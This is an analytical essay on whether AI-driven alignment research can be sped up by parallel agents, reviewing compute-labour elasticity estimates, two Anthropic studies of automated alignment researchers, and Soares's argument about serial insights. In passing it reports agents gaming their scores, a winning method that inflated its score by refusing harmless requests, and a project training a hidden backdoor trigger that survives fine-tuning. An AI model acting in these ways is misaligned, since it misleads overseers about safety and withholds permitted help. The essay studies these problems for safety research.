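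When σ is 0.5 and compute is fixed, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with γ as the serial fraction. Output therefore has a ceiling even if no step has to wait for another, because compute and labour are complements. Since γ is 0.5, the table also holds with the two inputs swapped. If σ is 0.5, a laboratory that buys a million times the compute and adds no researchers gets at most twice as much done. In practice it can use some of that compute to run AI agents, which count as labour.

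Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, to measure how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their first estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would mean that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

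A second estimate used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, instead of raw compute. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

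The estimates differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a thousand times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs a hundred times as much as before. In the first estimate, companies responded to cheaper compute by using so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their costs, as one would expect if compute can substitute for researchers. In the second, the price of experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if they couldn't do without them.

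Neither estimate is solid. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Being wrong by the same factor every year would not affect the estimates, but if the true ratio changed over time, it would distort them. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because the assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. They also treated all labour as equally skilled.

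The first estimate is fragile too. Better algorithms get more out of each chip, so compute has become cheaper faster than its rental price suggests. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for this, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The new estimate is below 1, the dividing line for the argument, though it is also compatible with 1 itself. Whitfill and Wu still call the results of their checks qualitatively similar. In an online discussion, Whitfill accepted the correction but noted that it assumes algorithms improve research computing as much as they improve the running of finished models.

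The choice between the two estimates depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. If researchers can keep learning what they need from runs of the same size, raw compute is the right input. If useful runs have to stay at a fixed fraction of the largest, even a thousandth, each one needs more compute as models grow, so the right input is the number of such runs. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed and say that more data is needed to settle it.

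### How the AI Futures Model handles both limits

Forecasters still have to choose numbers for these limits. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) models how fast AI could automate its own development, and it applies the two limits one after the other. It first adds up the coding work of people and AI agents and raises the total to a power of about 0.5, so a hundred times as many coders are equivalent to the original team working ten times as fast. It raises experiment compute to the power 0.65, so a hundred times the compute counts as 20 times. It then combines the two as slight complements, with a σ of roughly 0.87.

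That last step limits what coders can do. The forecasters are very uncertain about the speed-up from unlimited coding labour, with a 90 percent range from 2 to 201. Their earlier model left out experiment compute, and including it pushed the forecast date of a superhuman coder back by about a year.

In the model, research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, directly multiplies the output of the coders and computers, with no exponent to reduce its effect. Doubling taste therefore doubles research effort, whereas quadrupling the number of coders would slightly less than double it once compute limited them. Better taste drives the acceleration in most of the model's fastest scenarios.

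A 2026 update accounted for the time needed to retrain a model before a new algorithm can improve it, which made very fast acceleration less likely. One of the forecasters also worried about unforeseen serial bottlenecks, so in a quarter of the simulations this forecaster made the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at almost everything take at least six months.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, uses the Cobb–Douglas formula with a guessed exponent on labour of about 0.1 to 0.35. With compute fixed, a hundred times the labour would then produce only 1.6 to 5 times the research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses the same formula with an exponent of about two-thirds on compute and one-third on labour, so the same increase in labour would produce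 about 4.6 times the research.

Cobb–Douglas implies that a fixed number of researchers with infinite compute would make infinitely fast progress, which Lifland finds implausible. METR replies that this isn't so far-fetched, because developers with infinite compute would probably need only days or weeks to reach superintelligence, a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times. This is only a guess, but it is about as direct as any estimate of how much calendar time compute could save. It also assumes that a handful of rounds of experiments would be enough, because a few weeks allow no more than that if each experiment takes days.

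Estimates for smaller gains can draw on at least some experience. In a July analysis of Anthropic, METR (2026) guesses that, because research also needs compute, AI will have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.55.

### When the output is alignment

These economic models all need a measure of progress. For language models, A usually measures how little compute it takes to reach a given score, so halving the compute counts as doubling A. Alignment has no agreed equivalent. A team can report that it halved a model's sycophancy, but nobody knows how many such results add up to a model that people could trust to do alignment research. Without such a measure, no one can estimate λ, β or σ for alignment, so anyone who uses these formulas has to take the values from capability research.

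Borrowed values could be too pessimistic for alignment research. Alignment experiments often need less compute than capability experiments, as Carlsmith notes, so a compute shortage might hold back a large team of alignment agents less.

These estimates could also be far too optimistic, because the formulas treat progress as an accumulation of small gains. That works for efficiency, where ten improvements of 7 percent each roughly double the total, but a model may still deceive people after ten partial remedies for deception. The formulas also leave out results that are wrong without anyone noticing, such as a training method that only teaches a model to fool its graders. A million agents would produce more of these results too, and other agents would build on them. If people have to check each finding before anyone relies on it, and they can check only 20 a week, then agents that produce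 1,000 findings a week yield no more trusted results than agents that produce 20.

Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the gain from AI in any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. All three could differ between alignment and capabilities, even inside one company using the same agents for both. If each kind of research got a hundred times as many researchers, with an exponent λ of 0.7 for capabilities and 0.4 for alignment, capability research would move 25 times as fast as before and alignment research 6.3 times. Alignment would then make a quarter as much progress as it does now for the same advance in capabilities. If the exponents were swapped, it would make four times as much. Trammell's test could show which case is closer to the truth, at least for alignment problems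 where the agents' progress can be scored.

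## Alignment experiments run by parallel AI researchers

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 come close to the test Trammell proposes. In both, small teams of AI agents spent two to five days on alignment problems whose results a computer could score. The studies show what the agents achieved in that time and which steps still had to wait for people. Neither study varied the size of the team on a fixed problem, so they can't be used to estimate λ.

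### A weak teacher and a strong student

Wen and colleagues published the first study in April. It concerns weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only the answers of a less capable one. Burns and colleagues introduced the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a small-scale version of supervising AI systems smarter than people, with the weak model standing in for the people.

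In the April study, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies, and people's preferences supplied the correct answers. An experiment of this kind has three steps, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. Its accuracy afterwards is the weak performance.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. This gives the weak-to-strong performance.
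3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gives the ceiling.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small teacher model is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that reaches 65 percent has a PGR of 0.25, and one that reaches 79 percent has a PGR of 0.95. A student can beat its teacher because pre-training gave it a better grasp of the task, which the teacher's answers only have to draw out. But the student may also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes.

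### Nine agents for five days

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They used about 800 agent-hours, which cost roughly $18,000. The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' computers, so an agent had to send its model's predictions to a separate server, which returned only the PGR.

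Many of the agents' methods were simple. One scored 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. Others succeeded in directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

It is hard to turn this result into a speed-up. The human researchers stopped at 0.23, and nobody knows how long they would have needed to reach 0.97. They also had less working time. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. No single agent attempted the problem alone, so the result combines the benefit of using nine agents with the benefit of working through the night. One agent would need 33 days to work 800 hours. If it achieved as much per hour as the team did, running nine in parallel saved about four weeks.

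The agents also had plenty of time to learn from their results. They worked for an average of about 89 hours each, enough for more than 40 fine-tuning runs in a row even if every run took two hours.

### Different places to start

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools to look inside the model or giving some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine agents without assigned directions improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, although Anthropic notes that it still reached almost three times the human baseline.

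The unassigned agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student train on its own predictions. To measure this, Wen and colleagues sorted every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the entropy of the mix:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Entropy is 3.2 bits when nine agents work on nine different families, 1.6 bits when they split evenly among three, and zero when they all choose the same one. The unassigned team's entropy fell sharply early on, while the assigned team's stayed high.

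Wen and colleagues also tried fixing the ideas in advance by having Claude write a large pool of specific proposals for the agents to carry out. The agents made much less progress this way. The pool was heavily weighted towards a few types of idea, and many proposals that sounded sensible didn't work. An agent free to choose would have dropped those after the first bad result. The finding comes from development runs that the researchers didn't repeat at full scale, but it is evidence against trying to finish such a project in one round.

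An earlier Anthropic project also found an advantage for feedback. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that repairs a safety failure by adjusting the mix of training examples over 30 rounds. It did better than five mixes fixed in advance. They also tried to make up for missing feedback by generating ten times as many prompts as they needed and training on the 10 percent that drew the worst behaviour. On one kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), this left a failure rate of 19 percent, when the target was below 5. The comparison isn't quite fair, since A3 had 30 attempts at the mix and the alternatives had far fewer.

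### Ten failures, five agents each

In August, Chen and colleagues moved from one problem to ten, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) have since retitled their report *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that public benchmarks already measure.

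For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. In each cycle, an agent read the survey and the team's results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. Another model checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it and posted the result to a shared forum. The search continued for 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving, whichever came first.

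The score for one benchmark is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third has an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent. If the method doesn't improve one benchmark at all, its overall score is zero. This discourages agents from focusing on the easiest benchmark.

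The best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96 percent (for reward hacking). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. Chen and colleagues report that it closed 82 percent of the gap for deception, while the best human idea that passed the check on general abilities closed 51 percent.

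The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.9 to 10.9 hours. The average rises to 8.6 hours without the three failures, out of seven, for which no human idea both passed the check and improved the safety score. Both averages are close to the eight hours that a person had for one idea, so the agents saved little calendar time in matching the human proposals. Their advantage came from continuing to work after that point. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, because the human researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise anything. They add that researchers at the leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas.

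### About thirty experiments in a row

The number of methods per failure ranged from 44 to 221 and was typically about 150. With five agents sharing the work, each would run about 30 experiments, one after another. Chen and colleagues also ran two much larger searches, in which twelve agents worked for a week on models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights and tried to fix ten kinds of behaviour at once.

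| Search | Agents | Methods scored | Successive methods per agent | Hours per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure, small model | 5 | about 150 | 30 | up to 1.6 |
| Ten kinds of behaviour, 32 billion weights | 12 | 340 | 28 | 5.9 |
| Ten kinds of behaviour, 72 billion weights | 12 | 227 | 19 | 8.9 |

All three searches ran more experiments in sequence than in parallel. The team of five agents took two days to try 150 methods. At the same pace, a single agent would need ten days, and 150 agents could each try one method in under two hours. But each agent in the team could use the results of earlier experiments, including the other agents'. The results are therefore evidence for combining feedback with parallel work, and provide little evidence about what 150 agents could do in two hours.

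If a search ran for the full 48 hours, training took only about 15 of them. The agents spent the rest reading, writing code, and waiting for approval and scores. Faster agents or a faster evaluator could therefore shorten the search considerably without changing the experiments.

Averaged over the ten failures, the best score reached about 80 percent of its final value in the first quarter of the search, after seven or eight methods per agent. A laboratory could have stopped after half a day and kept most of the gain. Timing varied more in the two larger searches. The winning method appeared on the last day for the smaller model, but 80 hours before the end for the 72-billion-parameter model, where 112 further submissions failed to beat it.

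An early rise doesn't prove that the agents were learning, because chance alone can produce one. In 150 random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, the best of the first 38 is on average 81 percent as high as the best of them all. The changes the agents made are better evidence. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they began by training models on examples of good answers. Around halfway through, they switched to training on pairs of better and worse answers, a method that had started to score higher.

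Chen and colleagues tried to measure the value of shared results by removing the forum from the sycophancy search. After 150 methods, the agents had closed 17.1 percent of the gap without the forum and 23.3 percent with it. But they ran each version only once. Another version, in which the agents had the literature survey but no internet access, reached 29.4 percent. Losing internet access is unlikely to have helped by six points, so the six-point loss without the forum could easily be luck too. Chen and colleagues call the result suggestive and say that repeated runs of the same version differed by more than this.

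### When variety helps

The August study doesn't support the April finding that agents need different starting points. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of team on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each. One kind started with no human idea, one with a single idea for all five agents, and one with five different ideas. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

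Five different ideas made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. By the second half, entropy had fallen to about 0.4 bits out of a possible three for all three kinds of team. Variety didn't bring better results in the wider set of experiments either. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and scores kept rising as the agents refined that one technique.

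The August agents most likely converged on one method because they already had good ones to copy. Their survey covered techniques that other researchers had tested on these same failures, so converging was sensible. In April, the best of the published methods that the researchers tuned had scored only 0.23, so the agents needed to look more widely.

The two studies also gave their agents different assignments. The April directions were vague, whereas the August agents received a complete proposal and were told to carry it out faithfully before changing it. Such a proposal is closer to the pool of specific ideas that had slowed the April agents down. The April result may also be partly due to chance, since its main comparison had one team of each kind.

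Forcing agents to be original has had mixed effects. In two further searches, Chen and colleagues let agents train only methods that another model rated as surprising. The best of these matched or beat the ordinary methods on the benchmarks. In a separate audit, the surprising method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Assigning vague directions takes almost no effort and may help a great deal on a problem with no established solution, though agents will probably find a good method without them if one already exists.

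### The luckiest of 150

A search that keeps the method with the highest score tends to pick one whose score was inflated by luck. If 150 methods are equally good and the noise in each score has standard deviation σ, the highest score will be about 2.6σ above the method's true value, on average. This selection error grows with the number of methods.

If a model gets half the questions right on a 200-question benchmark, which is about the average size in the August study, σ is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points.

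| Equally good methods | Expected luck of the winner | On a 200-question benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 7 | 1.4σ | 5 points |
| 150 | 2.6σ | 9 points |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 14 points |

If 150 methods each had a true accuracy of 50 percent, the best would appear to get 59 percent by luck. Averaging several benchmarks reduces this error, and so does testing every method on the same questions, because some of the luck then affects them all. But the agents still had an advantage, because the human researchers submitted at most seven ideas for any one failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. On deception, the difference between 82 and 51 percent is probably too large for luck to explain.

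When methods really do differ, a wide search finds better ones as well as luckier ones. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true quality, and a_N the expected best of N draws from a standard bell curve, as in the comparison of agent teams. The winner's expected true advantage over the average method is

a_N × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

If the standard deviation of the methods' true quality (τ) equals that of the measurement error (σ), the top scorer among 150 methods is truly 1.9τ better than average, and half of its apparent lead is luck. Using four times as many test questions halves σ and raises the true advantage to 2.4τ. To get the same improvement by testing more methods, the laboratory would have to try about 1,500. Both can run in parallel, so neither need take much longer, but extra test questions usually take far less compute than extra training runs.

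A better test makes the choice more accurate, but the winning score is still too high, so researchers have to measure the winner again with a test they didn't use to choose it. Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods and kept a separate tool, Petri, for the final check. In a Petri audit, one AI model invents situations meant to draw out bad behaviour, and a judge rates the worst moment of each conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Agents in both studies sometimes tried to game their scores, which is another reason to keep a test they can't access.

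The audits suggest that methods at the top of the ranking may be little better than those in the middle. For deception, the winning method lowered the audit score from the untrained model's 7.5 to 5.7, and a method from the middle of the ranking lowered it to 5.4. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Selection error could produce this pattern, but so could agents overfitting their methods to the benchmarks, or real progress slowing. With only four methods audited for each of the two failures, Chen and colleagues leave the question open.

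### From small models to Claude

Wen and colleagues tested whether the April methods worked on other problems. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging code, because it relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much weaker on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. The method depended on how strongly the untrained model preferred one reply to the other, and those preferences were too faint. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely by asking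 for a single-letter answer. One attempt with one method is weak evidence that such methods can't transfer, but it shows that a score of nearly 1 on small models doesn't guarantee that a method will work on large ones.

Searching directly on the large model avoids the transfer problem. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65 percent of the safety gap in a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

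The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples, while developers of the open model Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Each solution took a little over an hour. This is the most encouraging result in either study for a laboratory with a few weeks to study a new model.

It covers much less than the full alignment training, though. Sonnet 5 worked on the same ten failures that the audit measured, while a released model has to behave well in many other ways. The 65 percent is also the highest of more than 50 scores on the audit that guided the search, so it is probably somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Anthropic describes the results as early positive signals.

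### Choosing what to measure

Wen and colleagues see evaluations as the next bottleneck. Agents must be able to optimize these evaluations without overfitting, and the August study gives several examples of why such evaluations are hard to design.

In one experiment, a team of agents optimized a method against a single prompt-injection benchmark, and it closed 71 percent of the gap. The same method closed 2 percent of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 12 percent on another. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on jailbreaks with 24 agents in three teams, each with a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but on average the winning methods barely improved results on the others, so adding agents would only have sped up optimization for the wrong target.

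The choice of side effects to watch for matters just as much. In the week-long search on the 32-billion-weight model, the highest-scoring submission scored more than twice as high as the eventual winner, partly by refusing harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this and added a check before the search began, so they rejected the submission. Without the check, they would have chosen a less useful model that only looked much better aligned.

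This preparation takes people's time. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten failures, that comes to about 2,000 to 3,000 items. At two minutes each, reading them would take 67 to 100 hours, not counting rejected benchmarks. Several people can share the reading, but the agents can't start on a failure until its benchmarks are ready.

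Agents may be able to design some tests without waiting for a person, though the evidence comes from a single task. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, describes three projects in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In one, four to six Claude agents had to train a hidden trigger into a model so that later fine-tuning wouldn't remove it. Their methods achieved the highest possible score almost at once, leaving no room for improvement. The agents then invented harder tests on their own and used them to find better methods. A second team did much the same. Arcadia's researchers consider this by far the most successful of the three projects.

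### Checking the results

Somebody still has to decide whether a winning method does what its score suggests. That decision is a serial step, and nobody should build on the method until it is made.

Suppose a team spends 14 days designing an evaluation, 56 days searching for a method and 7 days checking the winner, or 77 days in total. If agents do the search in two days, the project takes 23 days and is 3.3 times as fast. If a much larger team of agents does the search in an hour, the project still takes 21 days and is 3.7 times as fast. At that point, adding a second person to help with the checking would save more time than adding more GPUs.

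At present, checking is fairly quick. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than devising them would have. In the August study, each agent described its method before seeing any results and couldn't change the description later. A person therefore needs to read closely about only the few winning methods, out of some 1,600. Other models checked the rest.

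Larger searches may make the agents' work harder to check. Arcadia's teams produced a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours, and their written descriptions became steadily harder to follow. One researcher dismissed a whole run as worthless, but a later analysis of the logs found stretches of real work in it. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for scores will eventually produce methods that people can't easily verify.

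In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that human reviewers will miss more errors in automated research than in research by people. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be those people are worst at noticing. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. These problems are worst where no clear score exists. Chen and colleagues point out that the two Anthropic studies avoided most of these problems by using tasks with a clear score.

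Parallel agents make it harder to combine many results into a judgement about whether a model is safe, because the agents may share blind spots. Suppose three tests would each miss a deceptive model 10 percent of the time. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if a shared blind spot causes every miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect copies of one model to share more blind spots than different people do, because the copies have the same weights and training. A thousand copies could produce a thousand reassuring results in a day, but a person would still have to work out how many independent pieces of evidence those results amount to.

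## The argument that alignment waits on insights that come in sequence

Before the agents in Anthropic's two studies started work, people had already decided what to measure. Soares's 2022 argument is about an earlier stage, when researchers lack the right concepts and have nothing to score. It has four steps:

1. Solving alignment takes some insights that build on earlier ones.
2. Researchers can't divide these insights among themselves, because nobody can have the next one without understanding the last.
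3. Extra resources therefore don't make them arrive sooner.
4. The whole chain may take longer than the time left before AI is too capable to control.

Soares was thinking of extra researchers, not extra GPUs, but the reasoning covers both now that GPUs can run AI researchers.

Soares illustrates the argument with made-up numbers. Suppose aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) takes 1,000 person-years. 900 of them come in five-year chunks, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each, which adding people cannot shorten. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Anything that brings AGI two years closer is then fatal, even if it gets all 900 parallel person-years done.

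The example confused at least one reader. It only works if the four long chunks run in parallel, which makes the critical path 25 years instead of the 100 they would take in sequence. Another commenter's version is closer to the argument. It has three steps, each of which takes at least five years and can't start until the previous one is finished, so the project needs at least 15 years however many people join.

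Soares was mainly addressing people who do capability research because they think alignment will be easier with a more advanced model to study. They expected few calendar years to remain once such a model existed, but many researcher-years, because the best minds and plenty of money would arrive. Soares replied that the extra researcher-years would help only with work that people can divide among themselves.

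### What it costs to lose two years

Losing two years matters only if the field would otherwise have finished the chain with less than two years to spare. With 40 years left, Soares's imaginary field would finish despite the delay, and with ten it would fail even without the delay. Nobody knows how long the chain is or how much time is left, so the harm from losing two years is the probability that the loss keeps the field from finishing.

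Suppose a researcher thinks the field could have anywhere from 20 years too few to 20 years too many to finish the chain of insights, with every value in that range equally likely. The field then has a 50 percent chance of finishing the chain, and giving up two years lowers that to 45 percent. Success also requires finishing the parallel work. If the field has an independent 80 percent chance of doing that, its overall chance of success before giving up the two years is 40 percent. To keep the same overall chance after giving them up, it would have to raise its chance of finishing the parallel work from 80 percent to about 89 percent. If that chance started above 90 percent, no amount of extra parallel work could make up for the lost years.

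Soares holds that the parallel work isn't the bottleneck, so in these terms its chance of success is already high. That was debatable when, by one commenter's count, about 300 people worked on AI safety. It is more plausible now, because nine AI agents can do 800 hours of alignment experiments for $18,000. As parallel work gets cheaper, it makes less sense to give up calendar time for it.

This is an argument against developing the next model faster in order to have something better to experiment on, but not against running more experiments on existing models, unless the results also speed up capabilities.

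### Which problems have a score

Soares's rule of thumb is that the closer research is to observing how current systems behave, the more people can do it at once. Soares can imagine a very large number of people studying an artificial mind at the same time, given good enough tools for looking inside it. Research that needs a theory of minds or of optimization is more serial, and a lot of current work falls in between.

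Carlsmith's division of research by how people can check it gives a more practical test, with two kinds besides conceptual work:

| Kind of research | How people check it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a score improved | Reducing sycophancy or reward hacking |
| Normal science | Run further experiments to test the interpretation | Tracing which internal circuits produce a false answer |
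| Conceptual | Think and argue | Formal definitions of agency, overall safety cases |

Every problem on which Anthropic's automated researchers made large gains had a score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists more problems that have one, including resistance to jailbreaks and auditing games, where researchers try to find a flaw that somebody has hidden in a model. But frmsaul thinks other questions are hard to score, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is close to what worries Soares.

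But a problem without a score isn't necessarily serial. Cotton-Barratt counts the choice of benchmarks as conceptual work, and researchers often choose benchmarks without waiting decades for a new theory. The claim that the missing insights form a long chain needs other evidence, which Soares takes from history. General relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry seem to have needed somebody to withdraw for years and rethink the basic concepts. Soares also thinks fields tend to form around slightly wrong concepts, until a younger generation knows enough to see the problem and is fresh enough to replace them. If a field has to replace its concepts three times, the process will take more than five years.

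One commenter objected that these examples come from mathematics and theory, which are about the most serial work people do, whereas engineering has sped up enormously in wartime. The reply was that engineers can divide up a problem once someone has specified it, and nobody yet knows what solving alignment would involve, even in principle. That reply is weaker than it was in 2022 for the failures that benchmarks now measure, but it still seems right about systems much smarter than people.

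Perhaps people don't have to solve that harder problem themselves. Like Leike, Carlsmith would first aim for an AI that people can trust to do alignment research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building one takes no major conceptual advance, much as someone could build an AI that does physics without first doing much physics. But Carlsmith still assumes that getting from there to a safe superintelligence will take many ideas that can't be tested when they have to be judged. So alignment may well depend on a sequence of insights, with AIs doing most of the work to reach them.

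*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives less reason to expect that researchers will learn the concepts along the way. It argues that the fastest route to more powerful systems probably won't reveal much about how they work, and that a real science of AI would probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment.

### Dividing one line of thought

In another essay, Soares observes that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that four times as many researchers don't finish the work in about a quarter of the time. Skilled newcomers who have their own vision set off in a new direction. Soares guesses that good assistants and like-minded colleagues might make one such person twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, that would mean the person spends about half their time on thinking that nobody else can do. Soares also tried several ways to get leading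 researchers to pursue one idea together, and all of them failed.

Soares's explanation is that useful intuitions about alignment are rare and scattered over a very large space, so two people seldom share one. A commenter with experience in academia guessed that, even among competent researchers interested in the same topic, the chance that two see a new problem similarly enough, and get on well enough, to speed each other up might be between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. Ten researchers make 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one match is between 4 and 20 percent. A hundred researchers make 4,950 pairs, which should include between 5 and 25 matches. If the guess is about right, it isn't surprising that researchers in a tiny field failed to speed each other up, and a larger field might do better.

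Other commenters blamed the field's habits. They thought people enjoy inventing their own frameworks more than reading other people's, and that academic journals would at least have forced them to build on earlier work.

Neither explanation fits AI agents very well. Copies of the same model share their intuitions from the start and have no reputation to build. They have the opposite problem. In Anthropic's April study, agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches.

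When somebody asked online how to parallelize inherently serial theory work, the first answer was to take all other tasks off the theorist's hands, from literature searches to mowing the lawn, and to keep experts on call so that an hour's conversation replaces a week of reading. AI assistants can already do much of this. Such help shortens each step, but one person still has to do the thinking.

### Betting on many theories

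The other proposal in that discussion was to set up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that about 1 percent would succeed. This would start many lines of thought in the hope that one is short, rather than divide a single line among the teams.

In Soares's toy model, every vision would succeed, but only after 30 years, so betting on a hundred visionaries instead of one saves no time. A commenter replied that research times vary. If a project has the same chance of succeeding in any year, with an average wait of 30 years, then n projects produce their first success after 30/n years on average, as if they had divided the work perfectly. A third possibility combines the two, with at least 20 years of groundwork followed by a wait that averages ten.

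| How long one project takes | Average years to first success: 1 project | 10 projects | 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Same chance every year, average 30 | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 20 years of groundwork, then a wait averaging 10 | 30 | 21 | 20.1 |

Assuming a constant chance of success overstates how much parallel work speeds up theory, because it makes a breakthrough as likely in the first week as in any week of the twentieth year. A hundred people starting from nothing would then need less than four months, on average, to reach one. It seems more realistic to assume that a theory needs groundwork before luck can produce a breakthrough. In that case, running ten projects instead of one saves nine years, and adding another ninety saves less than one more year.

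Running many attempts in parallel does more to raise the chance of succeeding at all. If each team has an independent 1 percent chance, a hundred teams have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a thousand are almost certain to have one. Failed attempts also help, because a newcomer can read about a dead end in an afternoon instead of spending a year on it.

But somebody has to recognise the theory that works. The Air Force could fly its prototypes and see which was good. If a thousand teams produce ten correct theories of alignment and 990 wrong ones, all argued well, the field isn't much better off until people can tell which are correct.

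### Thinking each step faster

The best reply to Soares is that even if insights must come one at a time, each need not take an AI as long as it takes people. The figure of 25 years allows for people to learn a field, think for years, and perhaps wait for a generation without the old habits. An AI that thought 50 times as fast would do 25 years of thinking in six months. Soares quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Restarting an agent has the same effect much sooner, and in Tan and colleagues' restarts the new generation usually improved on the old one's best work.

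A model writes one token at a time, so beyond a certain point, adding GPUs produces more trains of thought but doesn't make each one faster. Faster chips finish a train of thought sooner, and so do better models that need fewer tokens to reach a conclusion. Soares's argument therefore holds up well if we only add more copies of a model, but much less well if the models also get better and faster.

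Mathematics provides the best evidence that machines can quickly do work that took people decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI systems weren't just finding counterexamples. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

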